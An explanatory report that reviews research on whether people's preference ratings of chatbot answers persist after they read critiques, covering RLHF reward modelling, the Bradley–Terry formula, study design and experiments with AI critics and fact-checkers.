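# Do human preference ratings of AI answers withstand counter-argument, and what follows for reward models?

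## What is a preference rating, and what would it mean for it to withstand counter-argument?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its output. Developers of chat assistants use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. A person who makes these judgements is called a rater (or an annotator or labeler). A preference rating is the judgement a rater records, either a score for one answer or a choice between two.

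A rater usually gives a preference rating once, fairly quickly, and without hearing the case against the answer they like. It is an open question whether they would keep the same rating after hearing that case, which matters because developers train on the original rating.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

The method took its modern shape in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers trained a neural network on these choices to give higher scores to the clips people preferred. They then trained a second network, which played the game or controlled the robot, to earn high scores from the first. About an hour of human feedback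 was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same with text. Their model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields six to 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, they trained the policy, the model that writes the answers, to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that imitated the contractors. In this last step, the reward model's score replaces human ratings of the answers.

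Collection today looks similar, though the interfaces differ. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better" in five steps, or in eight if the designers want to rule out ties. Developers usually reduce the rating to which answer won before they train on it, so much of that detail goes unused. Lambert also points out that the winning answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both can be wrong. He writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind current models comes from people and how much from other AI models.

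To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the formula converts two such numbers into the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards, A's minus B's. A gap of zero means a probability of 50%. A gap of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, means odds of four to one, so about 80% of people would pick A. Doubling the gap to 2.77 raises the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would change no prediction, because the gaps would stay the same.

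During training, the computer takes each recorded choice, calculates how probable the current scores make it, and adjusts the scores slightly to make it more probable. If A's score is 1.39 higher than B's, the rater has an 80% chance of choosing A and a 20% chance of choosing B, according to the scores. Because B is the less probable choice, choosing it changes the scores four times as much as choosing A would, and in the opposite direction.

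The formula leaves room for human error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it can be read as describing a noisy rater, whose answers follow an underlying scale of value but are sometimes reversed, most often when two options are close. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Under that assumption, the 80% above becomes 77%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. But neither version has a term for whether the rater has heard an objection. If a rater changed their mind after hearing one, and somebody recorded the new choice, it would be treated as just another data point.

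### A rater meets an objection

In an invented example, a rater named Ines compares two chatbot answers to a user who asked why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. Answer A is friendly, well organised and confident, but it wrongly says that water boils at a higher temperature at altitude, so the pot takes longer to get there. Answer B correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there, so the pasta sits in cooler water, but it is two clipped sentences with a typo. Ines picks Answer A.

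Raters like Ines exist, more plausibly among crowd workers than among experts. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used GPT-4 to write answers to 40 general questions in twelve versions, including some with planted factual errors, some with bad grammar, and some cut to half the length. It then computed Elo ratings from people's choices, using the chess rating system, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Among crowd workers, answers with several major factual errors scored 1025, and correct but short answers scored 970. This small gap corresponds to about a 58% chance of picking the wrong answer over the short, correct one. A smaller group of expert raters, each with at least a master's degree, favored the correct but short answers, which scored 1029 against 892 for those with major errors.

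In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of people to score the overall quality of answers and another to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers also checked a sample carefully themselves and found that crowd workers had missed factual errors, especially in answers with an assertive tone. Some raters may not read far enough to see an error. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of reading behaviour, raters tended to skip the later part of an answer, and they went back to the answer they had chosen more often than to the one they had rejected.

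Now Ines reads a critique, a text that points out faults in an answer. A person or a model can write one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write a critique when given a question and an answer. The critique Ines reads is: "Answer A is wrong about boiling. Lower air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature, and that is why the pasta needs longer." The researchers running the test ask her to choose again, and she either keeps A or switches to B.

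A favourable rating persists if the rater still prefers the answer after reading a critique of it. The persistence rate is the share of initially favourable ratings that persist, and the revision rate is the share that don't. If 100 raters choose answer A, and 70 still choose it after all 100 have read the critique, the persistence rate is 70% and the revision rate is 30%.

This is different from stability, which is whether Ines would give the same rating on another day without seeing a critique. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of the pairs. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample was tiny and the pairs were unusual (one answer drew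 on the user's personal details and the other did not), so the true figure could easily lie ten points away in either direction. Still, about a third of the preferences were not repeated, even though nobody had argued against them. A study in which a third of ratings change after a critique therefore shows very little about the critique's effect, unless a comparison group has rated twice without one.

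Whether a rating persists is also separate from whether it is correct. Ines could choose A every day for a year and defend it against every critic, and she would still be wrong, because water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Conversely, a rater who correctly picked B might abandon it after reading a clever but false argument against it.

Much of what raters judge can't be settled by facts. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. A critique of a poem can still be perceptive or silly, but people will disagree about which it is.

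### Sound and unsound critiques

Whether Ines should change her rating depends on whether the critique is sound. A critique is sound if the fault it alleges is real and matters, and unsound otherwise. The critique about boiling was sound. "Answer A is wrong that pasta takes longer in the mountains, it actually cooks faster" would be unsound because it is false, and "Answer A should have used a bulleted list" would be unsound because a list hardly matters for this question.

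Models often write unsound critiques. Saunders and colleagues count a critique as helpful if it identifies a legitimate shortcoming, which is close to the meaning of "sound" here, but their set-up made the model produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and such a critique can only be false or petty. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise computer code and had contractors mark each critique for "hallucinated bugs" (faults that did not exist) and "nitpicks". Longer critiques caught more of the real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. Because a single critique can contain both a serious, true objection and a false one, it is more sensible to apply the word "sound" to each alleged fault than to the whole text.

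Crossing the two kinds of critique with the two things a rater can do gives four cases:

| | Rater changes the rating | Rater keeps the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sound critique | Good response | Failure, unless the rater had already counted the fault or other merits outweigh it |
| Unsound critique | Failure | Good response |

If Ines keeps A after reading about boiling points, only because it reads nicely, a fluent but false answer stays in the training data as the winner. But she may have a good reason to keep it, as the exceptions in the table show. She may have spotted the error the first time and still found A more useful, or B may be worse. If B had explained that pasta takes longer because gravity is weaker on a mountain, the critique of A would be just as sound, but A might still deserve to win because the rating only compares the two answers. An unchanged rating therefore doesn't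 show that the rater was wrong unless someone has also checked the critique and the other answer.

The opposite failure is giving in to a bad argument. If Ines drops A because a critique falsely claims that pasta cooks faster at altitude, she ends up with the correct answer, B, only by luck. A rater this easily swayed would abandon a correct answer just as readily, and the reward model would then learn from a mistake the critique had caused. McAleese and colleagues likewise warn that bugs hallucinated by their own tool could mislead people into errors they might otherwise have avoided.

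A high persistence rate is therefore neither good nor bad by itself. Suppose two raters each read ten sound critiques and ten unsound ones, and each sound critique is conclusive. The first changes her rating after every sound critique and after none of the unsound ones. The second decides by coin toss and happens to change her rating ten times. Both have a persistence rate of 50%. Telling them apart requires counting the sound and unsound critiques separately, which requires knowing which is which. The usual solution is to insert the fault deliberately. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and record what they had done, partly because contractors can struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims about an unaltered answer.

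### What the record leaves out

A standard training pipeline records that Ines preferred A, and nobody goes back to her to check whether her preference persists. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, and Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason. They found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But agreement between raters doesn't show that their preferences would persist, since two raters can agree because the same confident tone misled both.

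Cost remains a serious obstacle. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes data collection as still the "critical bottleneck" of the method, and Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at roughly $500,000. Asking every rater a second time would nearly double the human work, not counting the work of writing and checking critiques.

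In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) argues that standard pipelines assume a preference exists independently of how and when one asks for it, so that one rating per pair is enough and errors will average out over a large dataset. He adds that these pipelines have no mechanism for correcting a rating afterwards. Lambert also doubts that preferences are stable, writing that they drift both during and after labelling. He sees this as a problem for any method that collects a label once and later trains on it repeatedly.

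Persistence is unobserved for almost all the ratings that developers train on. Ines's preference for A is recorded the same way, and has the same effect on the reward model, whether she would have switched to B after reading the critique or kept defending A. There also seems to be no controlled study that took people who preferred one of two model answers, showed them a critique of it, and asked them to choose again. The existing evidence comes from experiments that changed some part of that design.

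## How can one measure whether a critique moves a rater?

Pollsters have asked what researchers now call counter-argument questions since at least 1939, when one appeared in a survey for *Fortune* magazine. The interviewer asks for an opinion, raises an objection, and asks whether the person still holds the opinion. *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (Marshall, 2018) collected 287 of these questions from an archive of American polls. In a 2017 poll, for example, 28% of people who wanted all private health plans to cover maternity care withdrew their support when asked what they would think if this made some people pay for benefits they don't use. Across all 287 questions, the share of people who gave up their first answer averaged 38% and ranged from 2% to 86%.

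This would be almost the same test that Ines took if the policy were a chatbot's answer and the objection a critique. But the 38% is hard to interpret because it includes people who moved to "don't know" or refused to answer, as well as those who changed sides. Marshall also had no comparison group that heard the same question again without an objection, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answer anyway. The 38% can still serve as a baseline for telling strong arguments from weak ones, as he proposes.

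### Asking the same person twice

In a before-and-after design, a rater judges an answer, reads a critique of it, and judges it again. Researchers can then measure the persistence rate directly, as the share of raters who favoured the answer at the start that still favour it after the critique.

The design also needs fewer raters, because it compares each rater with themselves, so it matters less that some are generous and others harsh. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an estimate of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation), researchers need about 1,000 people if each answers once, but only 200 to 600 if each answers before and after, depending on how closely the two answers correlate.

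The drawback is that researchers pick these raters because their first rating was high. A rating depends partly on the answer and partly on the moment, such as the rater's mood, or which paragraph they happened to skim. Among the answers that got top marks, an unusual number had luck on their side, and the luck mostly won't repeat. The second ratings will therefore be lower on average, even if nothing happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its expected size is:

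E[second rating | first = x] = m + ρ(x − m)

The left-hand side is the average second rating among people whose first rating was x. On the right, m is the average of all ratings, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between first and second ratings when nobody sees a critique. There is no regression if ρ is 1, and if ρ is 0, the expected second rating is m whatever the first rating was. The formula assumes that ratings have the same average and spread on both occasions, and that the relationship between them is a straight line.

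Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7, the average is 4.5, and ρ is 0.6. For raters who first gave a 7, the expected second rating is 4.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 6.0, a fall of one point without any argument. For raters who first gave a 2, the expected second rating is 3.0, a rise of one point. If a researcher shows a critique only to raters who gave a 7, and their average falls to 6, the critique may have had no effect. If it falls to 5, the critique probably accounts for one of the two points.

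Choices between two answers regress in the same way. If a rater would pick Answer A on 80% of occasions and picks it today, there is a 20% chance that she picks B next time, assuming the occasions are independent. They rarely are within one sitting, because she remembers her earlier choice.

Developers seldom know how noisy their ratings are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used RLHF datasets. They found some repeats in PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. But the team selected its 44 exact repeats because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these repeats can't show how often such differences occur. The team also reports that scores differed by that much in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges,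 about 20%. This isn't a clean measure of noise either, because the two replies were not identical in more than half of the 136 pairs, and a person may have had good reason to score them differently.

### Asking different people

Alternatively, one can split raters into two groups at random. One group sees only the answers, the other also sees a critique, and everyone rates once. Saunders and colleagues did this with summaries of fairly long passages. They used three kinds of summary, each with or without model-written critiques, and had a different labeler rate the summary from 1 to 7 in each of the six conditions.

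In this design, raters have no earlier rating to defend. Regression to the mean doesn't arise either, because the researchers don't select anyone for a high first rating. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference between their ratings beyond what chance would produce is due to the critique.

But researchers can't tell which members of the critique group would have favoured the answer without the critique. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters choose Answer A without a critique, and 50 of another 100 choose it with one. If the critique pushed nobody towards A, then 20 of the 70 people who would have chosen A changed their minds, a revision rate of 29%. But if the critique seemed so petty that all 30 of B's supporters switched to A, then 50 of A's 70 supporters must have switched to B, a rate of 71%. Every revision rate between these two fits the same data. The true rate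 is probably near the bottom of that range, since few people like an answer more after reading an attack on it, but this is an assumption.

A study with separate groups can show that critiques lower ratings on average, but not what share of the people who liked an answer stopped liking it.

### Baseline, net effect and selectivity

Researchers can fix both problems by combining the designs. Everyone rates once. The researchers then show a critique to a random half of the people who favour the answer, and ask both halves to rate again. The revision rate in the half that saw no critique is the re-rating baseline. The net effect of the critique is the revision rate in the other half minus this baseline. Since both halves were selected in the same way, they regress to the mean by the same expected amount, which the subtraction removes.

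The time between ratings has to be the same for both halves. People who rate again after a few minutes will mostly remember their choice, whereas the ten raters in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study did not repeat 32% of their choices after three days.

A large net effect could still come from raters who give in to any critique. Selectivity accounts for this by subtracting the revision rate after unsound critiques from the rate after sound ones.

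In an invented example, 40 of 100 raters who favour a flawed answer revise their rating after a sound critique, and 12 of 100 similar raters revise without seeing a critique. Of 100 raters who favour a sound answer, 25 revise after an unsound critique. The net effect of the sound critique is 40 − 12 = 28 percentage points, and selectivity is 40 − 25 = 15 points. So these raters respond to critiques, but much of their response doesn't depend on whether the critique is right.

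With groups of 100, the selectivity figure also has a wide 95% margin of error, about 13 points either way, so the true value could be anything from 2 to 28.

Selectivity has another weakness, because the 40% and the 25% come from different answers. Raters may change their minds less often about a sound answer even without a critique. If only 5% do so, the unsound critique has a net effect of 20 points, and the two net effects differ by only 8 points. A careful study therefore needs a baseline for each kind of answer. Using both critiques on the same flawed answer would avoid this problem, but the unsound critique may prompt raters to look again and find the real fault.

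Selectivity also requires researchers to know which critiques are sound. Studies of political argument often avoid this question. *The Limits of Deliberative Discussion*, for instance, tests a model of a single exchange of arguments on respondents to a French survey, and assumes that the arguments on both sides are equally good. Selectivity has no meaning under that assumption, though it may be a reasonable one for a contested policy. To know which critiques were sound, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw, describe the flaw, and then check whether other labelers had found it.

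### What can distort the result

Asking people the same question twice may change what they say. They may stick to their first answer to look consistent, or they may take the repeated question as a sign that a different answer is wanted. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested which of these happens by randomly assigning Americans to a before-and-after design or to separate groups. Their clearest result concerned a proposal to let the US government negotiate drug prices, which more than 90% of people supported at first. The objection that it could limit access to new drugs cut support by 23 points, to 72%, in the separate groups, but by 51 points, to 42%, among people who had already given an opinion.

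The researchers think that people took the repeated question as an invitation to change their answer, or used it to say what they thought of the argument rather than the policy. The before-and-after design also gave larger effects in a companion experiment on statehood for Washington, D.C. (9.5 points versus 5.6 for one argument, and 9.2 versus 2.2 for the other), but these differences could be due to chance.

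Other researchers found no such inflation. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and got similar results from both. Jordan and colleagues then ran six experiments on 13,163 people and found slightly smaller effects when people had already given an answer, as you would expect if they wanted to look consistent.

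The conflict may come from what happened between the two questions. In most of Jordan and colleagues' experiments, people saw a new fact, a party's position or a different wording. McDonald and Hanmer gave people an argument and immediately repeated the question, which is much closer to showing Ines a critique and asking her to choose again. Inflated revision rates therefore look like the bigger danger here, although the strong evidence for them comes from one argument about drug prices.

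A group that re-rates without a critique only partly solves this, because its members also answer twice but get no reason to change their ratings. Selectivity is less vulnerable, because sound and unsound critiques both hint that the rater should reconsider. In the invented example, if the hint alone produced 10 points of the 40% and 10 points of the 25%, the critique's argument would account for only 18 points of the net effect, but selectivity would still be 15 points.

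Asking raters whether the critique changed their mind is likely to give biased answers. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking about Attitude Change*, show this bias by comparing answers to such questions with the results of randomised experiments. People may not notice that their opinion has changed. Jordan and colleagues recount that in one of the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, many students gave a different answer the second time and then reported that their opinion hadn't changed.

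A critique's style can also affect whether a rater revises. If experts write each sound critique as a calm paragraph and a model writes the unsound ones as long lists of complaints, a difference in revision rates might be a response to length or tone. The sound and unsound critiques should therefore match in length and tone, and each should contain only one alleged fault. Otherwise length will be confounded with soundness, since McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques contain more imaginary faults.

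Raters may also treat a critique differently if they know that an AI wrote it. Some will trust it more and others will dismiss it, probably depending on the subject and their experience with chatbots. McAleese and colleagues never told contractors who had written the critiques they were comparing. Saunders and colleagues showed labelers each critique with the model's own estimate of how helpful it was, so the estimate rather than the argument could have swayed them. Hiding the source is the simplest remedy. To measure how much the source matters, researchers can label identical critiques as human or AI at random.

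Finally, a choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one, so it can miss the effect of a critique. If a critique lowers a rater's chance of choosing A from 94% to 60%, she has lost most of her preference under the Bradley–Terry model. But she will probably still choose A, in which case the record will show no change. Another rater might switch after her chance of choosing A falls only from 51% to 49%. Asking raters to mark the strength of their preference on a graded scale would detect the first rater's change even if she still chose A.

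### The minimum design

A study of pairwise ratings would need two sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair, the target, that many raters are likely to prefer. In one set, the target is well written but contains a planted fault serious enough that experts who know about it choose the other answer. In the other set, the target has no serious fault and experts agree that it is better. Someone then writes one critique of each target, sound for the flawed targets and unsound for the others. A different person should check the critiques, because McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own critiques more highly than independent raters did.

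Raters compare the two answers in a pair on a graded scale, without knowing that a critique may follow. The researchers keep everyone who prefers the target and assign them at random to see its critique or not. Randomising at this point, rather than before the first rating, lets the researchers balance the groups on how strongly people preferred the target. After the same delay, everyone sees both answers again and rates them on the same scale. This produces four groups:

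| Target answer | What raters see before rating again | What the revision rate is for |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Both answers and a sound critique | Response to a sound critique |
| Flawed | Both answers only | Re-rating baseline for flawed answers |
| Better than the alternative | Both answers and an unsound critique | Response to an unsound critique |
| Better than the alternative | Both answers only | Re-rating baseline for better answers |

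The difference between the first two rows is the net effect of sound critiques, and the difference between the last two is the net effect of unsound ones. Selectivity is the first row minus the third. Comparing the two net effects shows whether selectivity remains when each kind of answer is measured against its own baseline.

Each rater should see only one critique. In Marshall's polls, respondents were about four percentage points more likely to switch for each earlier counter-argument on the same issue, so a rater who has already read three critiques may be easier to move.

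If the true rates matched the invented example, with a 12% baseline for both kinds of answer, the study would need about 225 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the net effects. The four groups would need 900 raters who prefer the target. If seven in ten raters prefer it at first, the study would have to recruit about 1,300. It should spread them over many pairs of answers, or the result might depend on a few unusually persuasive critiques.

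Researchers would also have to count the raters who leave before the second rating. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* notes that the promised gains in precision rest on the assumption that the choice of design doesn't shrink the sample. Losing raters could also bias the result here. If raters annoyed by a critique tend to quit, those who remain will look more open to persuasion than raters in general are.

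Using planted faults limits how far the findings would generalize. McAleese and colleagues report that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than the bugs contractors had caught in ordinary model output. A rater learns more from a critique that reveals a serious, well-hidden fault than from one that repeats what she already noticed, so the study would probably overstate how often an ordinary critique changes a rating.

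## Do people rate model answers lower when they are shown critiques?

On average, people rate model answers lower when they are shown critiques, at least when they score one answer at a time. There is weaker evidence that critiques help people choose between two answers, the judgement developers usually train on. The experiments also differ from the minimum design above in an important way, because they compare different people or ask whether an answer is correct instead of how good it is.

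### Scores for a single summary

Saunders and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2022. Their labelers judged summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story about a quiet king. The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

In the main experiment, labelers listed every fault they could find in a summary and then scored it from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt and edit. Labelers working alone gave the model's summaries an average score of 5.6 and found fault with 54% of them. Labelers who saw critiques gave an average of 4.9 and found fault with 78%.

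A different labeler worked in each condition, so these averages can't show how many people would have changed their minds. The average would fall by 0.7 if almost everyone became slightly stricter, or if three-quarters of the scores stayed the same and the rest, where only the critique revealed a fault, fell by about three points each. In the first case, nearly every favourable rating might stay favourable, while in the second, many would become unfavourable.

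The setting probably also affected the size of the drop. Both groups were looking for faults, so even the labelers without critiques were more critical than someone like Ines, who just picks the answer she likes. This could have made the effect of the critiques look smaller. But the model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of labelers, so they may have found its critiques unusually convincing.

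In an earlier trial, labelers found an average of 0.74 faults per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques, and 1.31 with eight. They took around six minutes in each case, so they didn't find more faults by working longer. They may have made some of the time for critiques by reading less of the passage, since the instructions in the main experiment were to read only as much of it as they needed.

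### Were the harsher labelers right?

A lower score is an improvement only if the faults are real. Saunders and colleagues tested this with their deliberately flawed summaries. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the 18-point improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points.

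The critiques therefore helped people see real faults that they would have missed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests that raters who go back to their chosen answer may be confirming that it is good, rather than checking what is wrong with the one they rejected. This may help explain why critiques work, since they point out faults that raters might not look for themselves.

Still, labelers missed the intended flaw more than half the time, even when shown eight critiques. In many of these cases, the flaw may not have appeared in any of the critiques, so the misses don't show that labelers resisted the argument.

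The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the faults that labelers listed were valid. They accepted 73% of the faults listed without critiques and 71% of those listed with critiques. Saunders and colleagues take this as reassurance that labelers weren't accepting bad critiques more often. The proportion of valid faults hardly changed, but labelers with critiques listed more faults overall. Valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Roughly one in three of the additional faults was therefore invalid.

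So part of the drop in scores may be undeserved. The published averages combine sound and unsound critiques, so they don't reveal selectivity.

### Choosing between two answers

Before settling on this task, Saunders and colleagues tried showing critiques to people comparing two answers. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the view of a group of five people who had worked without critiques. Critiques written by humans made individual labelers significantly more accurate by this standard. Critiques written by the model produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance. The team dropped the comparison task because detecting any effect took much more effort and labeling.

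The human critiques may have worked better because they were more helpful. In a separate test, labelers judged the model's critiques to be helpful substantially less often than critiques by people. The main test could show that critiques make a careless rater agree with careful ones, but its standard of correctness had a weakness. If a critique revealed an error that all five people had missed, and the labeler changed her choice because of it, her new choice would count as a mistake.

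McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using programming puzzles, where automated tests can show which solution works. They gave contractors one working and one failing solution, with a model-written critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working one and couldn't run the code. The critiques didn't help significantly. The researchers think the critic couldn't find the bugs, because they had sampled many solutions to get pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but only one critique of each. The result shows little about how raters respond to a good critique, since they may rarely have seen one.

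*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment in which 32 graduates, mostly experienced annotators, answered exam questions that were too hard for most of them. At one stage they saw two AI solutions to a question. At the next stage they also saw two AI critiques, which compared the solutions and argued for an answer. With solutions from a small model, the critiques raised accuracy from 53% to 56% in mathematics and from 59% to 67% in English. With a larger model, accuracy in mathematics rose from 69% to 70%.

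If each test had 64 questions, as in the team's other experiments, these gains amount to only two, five and one more correct answers. Confidence in mathematics rose more noticeably with the small model's solutions, from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. The critiques seem to have reassured the annotators, even though they made little difference to whether the final answer was right.

Critiques might also lower scores without changing choices. A rater who sees critiques of two answers may think less of both and still prefer the same one. Her scores would fall, but the record of which answer won would stay the same, so a reward model trained on that record would learn nothing from the critiques.

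### Answers that a first rater called flawless

Another result from McAleese and colleagues bears more directly on whether favourable ratings persist. They took a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. They ran their critic on these answers, and whenever it flagged a problem, they asked a person to review the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

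The 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% comes only from those that the critic had flagged. If the critic was any good, the flagged answers were worse to begin with, so the 18-point difference can't be attributed to the critiques alone.

Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and a second rater without a critique would mark down 60 of them (6%). If the critic flags 250 answers that include all 60, the second rater would mark down 24% of the flagged answers without reading any critiques. The critic would have been very good at selecting answers to flag, but its arguments would have had no effect on the ratings. If the critic instead flags answers at random, the second rater would mark down only 6% of the flagged answers without critiques, and the arguments could account for the entire 18-point difference between 6% and 24%.

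The truth is probably in between, and it depends partly on how many answers the critic flagged, which McAleese and colleagues don't report alongside these figures. If it flagged half of them, the filter could explain at most 12 of the 24 points. In a proper control, another group would have reviewed the same flagged answers without the critiques. This would also have accounted for regression to the mean.

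The two percentages also measure slightly different things, since the 6% comes from people's ratings and the 24% comes from reviewers' statements about what the critique had found. As Graham and Coppock showed for political opinions, people are poor judges of what has changed their minds.

In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer did not report a serious problem. Some reviewers may have dismissed a good critique because they liked the answer. But many of the critiques were probably bad, since McAleese and colleagues say that their critic still reports nonexistent bugs and nitpicks fairly often. Other critiques may have described real but minor faults.

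The team's work on code suggests that some of the scepticism was sensible. Contractors who started their code reviews from the critic's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the critic's own, but more than reviews that contractors wrote without the critic's help.

The result shows that people given a critique often disagree with an earlier rater, which is useful for cleaning up a dataset. But these reviewers may not have included the person who had called the answer flawless, so we can't conclude that the earlier rater would have changed their mind.

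### What happens when the AI is wrong

Raters may also give in to an AI that is mistaken. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

The best recent test is also from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already investigated each sentence. The researchers set up ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group saw none of the fact-checker's work, while others saw various combinations of its search results, quotes from websites, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and was right only about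 60% of the time.

People who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict judged 86% of sentences correctly when the verdict was right, compared with 71% for people without help. But when the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, who got 61.5% right. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve significantly overall. The researchers had warned people in several places that the fact-checker could be mistaken.

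Search results and quotes alone worked better. People who saw only these judged 79% of sentences correctly when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and 64% when it was wrong. The 64% was not statistically different from the accuracy of people working alone. This was the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. Ines, for example, would see a quote from a physics textbook about air pressure and boiling points, but would not be told that Answer A is wrong.

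The fact-checker's report differs slightly from a critique because it could defend a sentence as well as attack it, and people were judging truth rather than overall quality. But because the researchers knew which verdicts were right, the experiment comes close to testing whether correct verdicts persuade people more than wrong ones. The results suggest that a rater's willingness to change a judgment can be mostly deference. If an experiment had used only correct critiques, the full report would have seemed the most helpful.

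The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 83% of all sentences correctly without help, up from 75%. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full report with a confidence score significantly reduced it. Developers often employ the same raters for months, so an effect measured on newcomers may not last. It could last on harder material, where even practised raters miss a lot. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that the early successes with critiques came from tasks that were fairly simple compared with problems that demand deep expertise.

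### The same person, before and after

None of these experiments had the same people rate an answer before and after a critique, and it still seems that no published experiment has. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recorded the same people's judgements before and after hearing arguments, but they asked which answer was correct rather than which was better.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They chose between two answers and stated how confident they were. They then questioned a chatbot, GPT-3.5, about the problem and stated their confidence again. Half first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and the researchers had picked the questions so that the model's answer was correct three times out of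 four.

People moved strongly towards the model's answer, and the researchers estimate that the probability they gave it rose from 53% to 81%. Reading both arguments first made people more cautious. On average, the odds they gave the model's answer roughly tripled, compared with a fivefold increase among people who had not read the arguments. Those who had read them were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

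This suggests that counter-argument can restrain people's trust in an AI's answer. But people read the two arguments before talking to the chatbot, when most had no firm opinion, since their first guesses were barely better than chance. Ines reads the critique after she has already decided that she likes Answer A.

In a second study, researchers showed 106 freelancers an answer by GPT-4 with an argument for it, asked how confident they were in the answer, and then had them spend about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Each person did this for 48 questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. After the research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The list didn't improve accuracy. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74%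 for those without it, and experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would have led to useful research.

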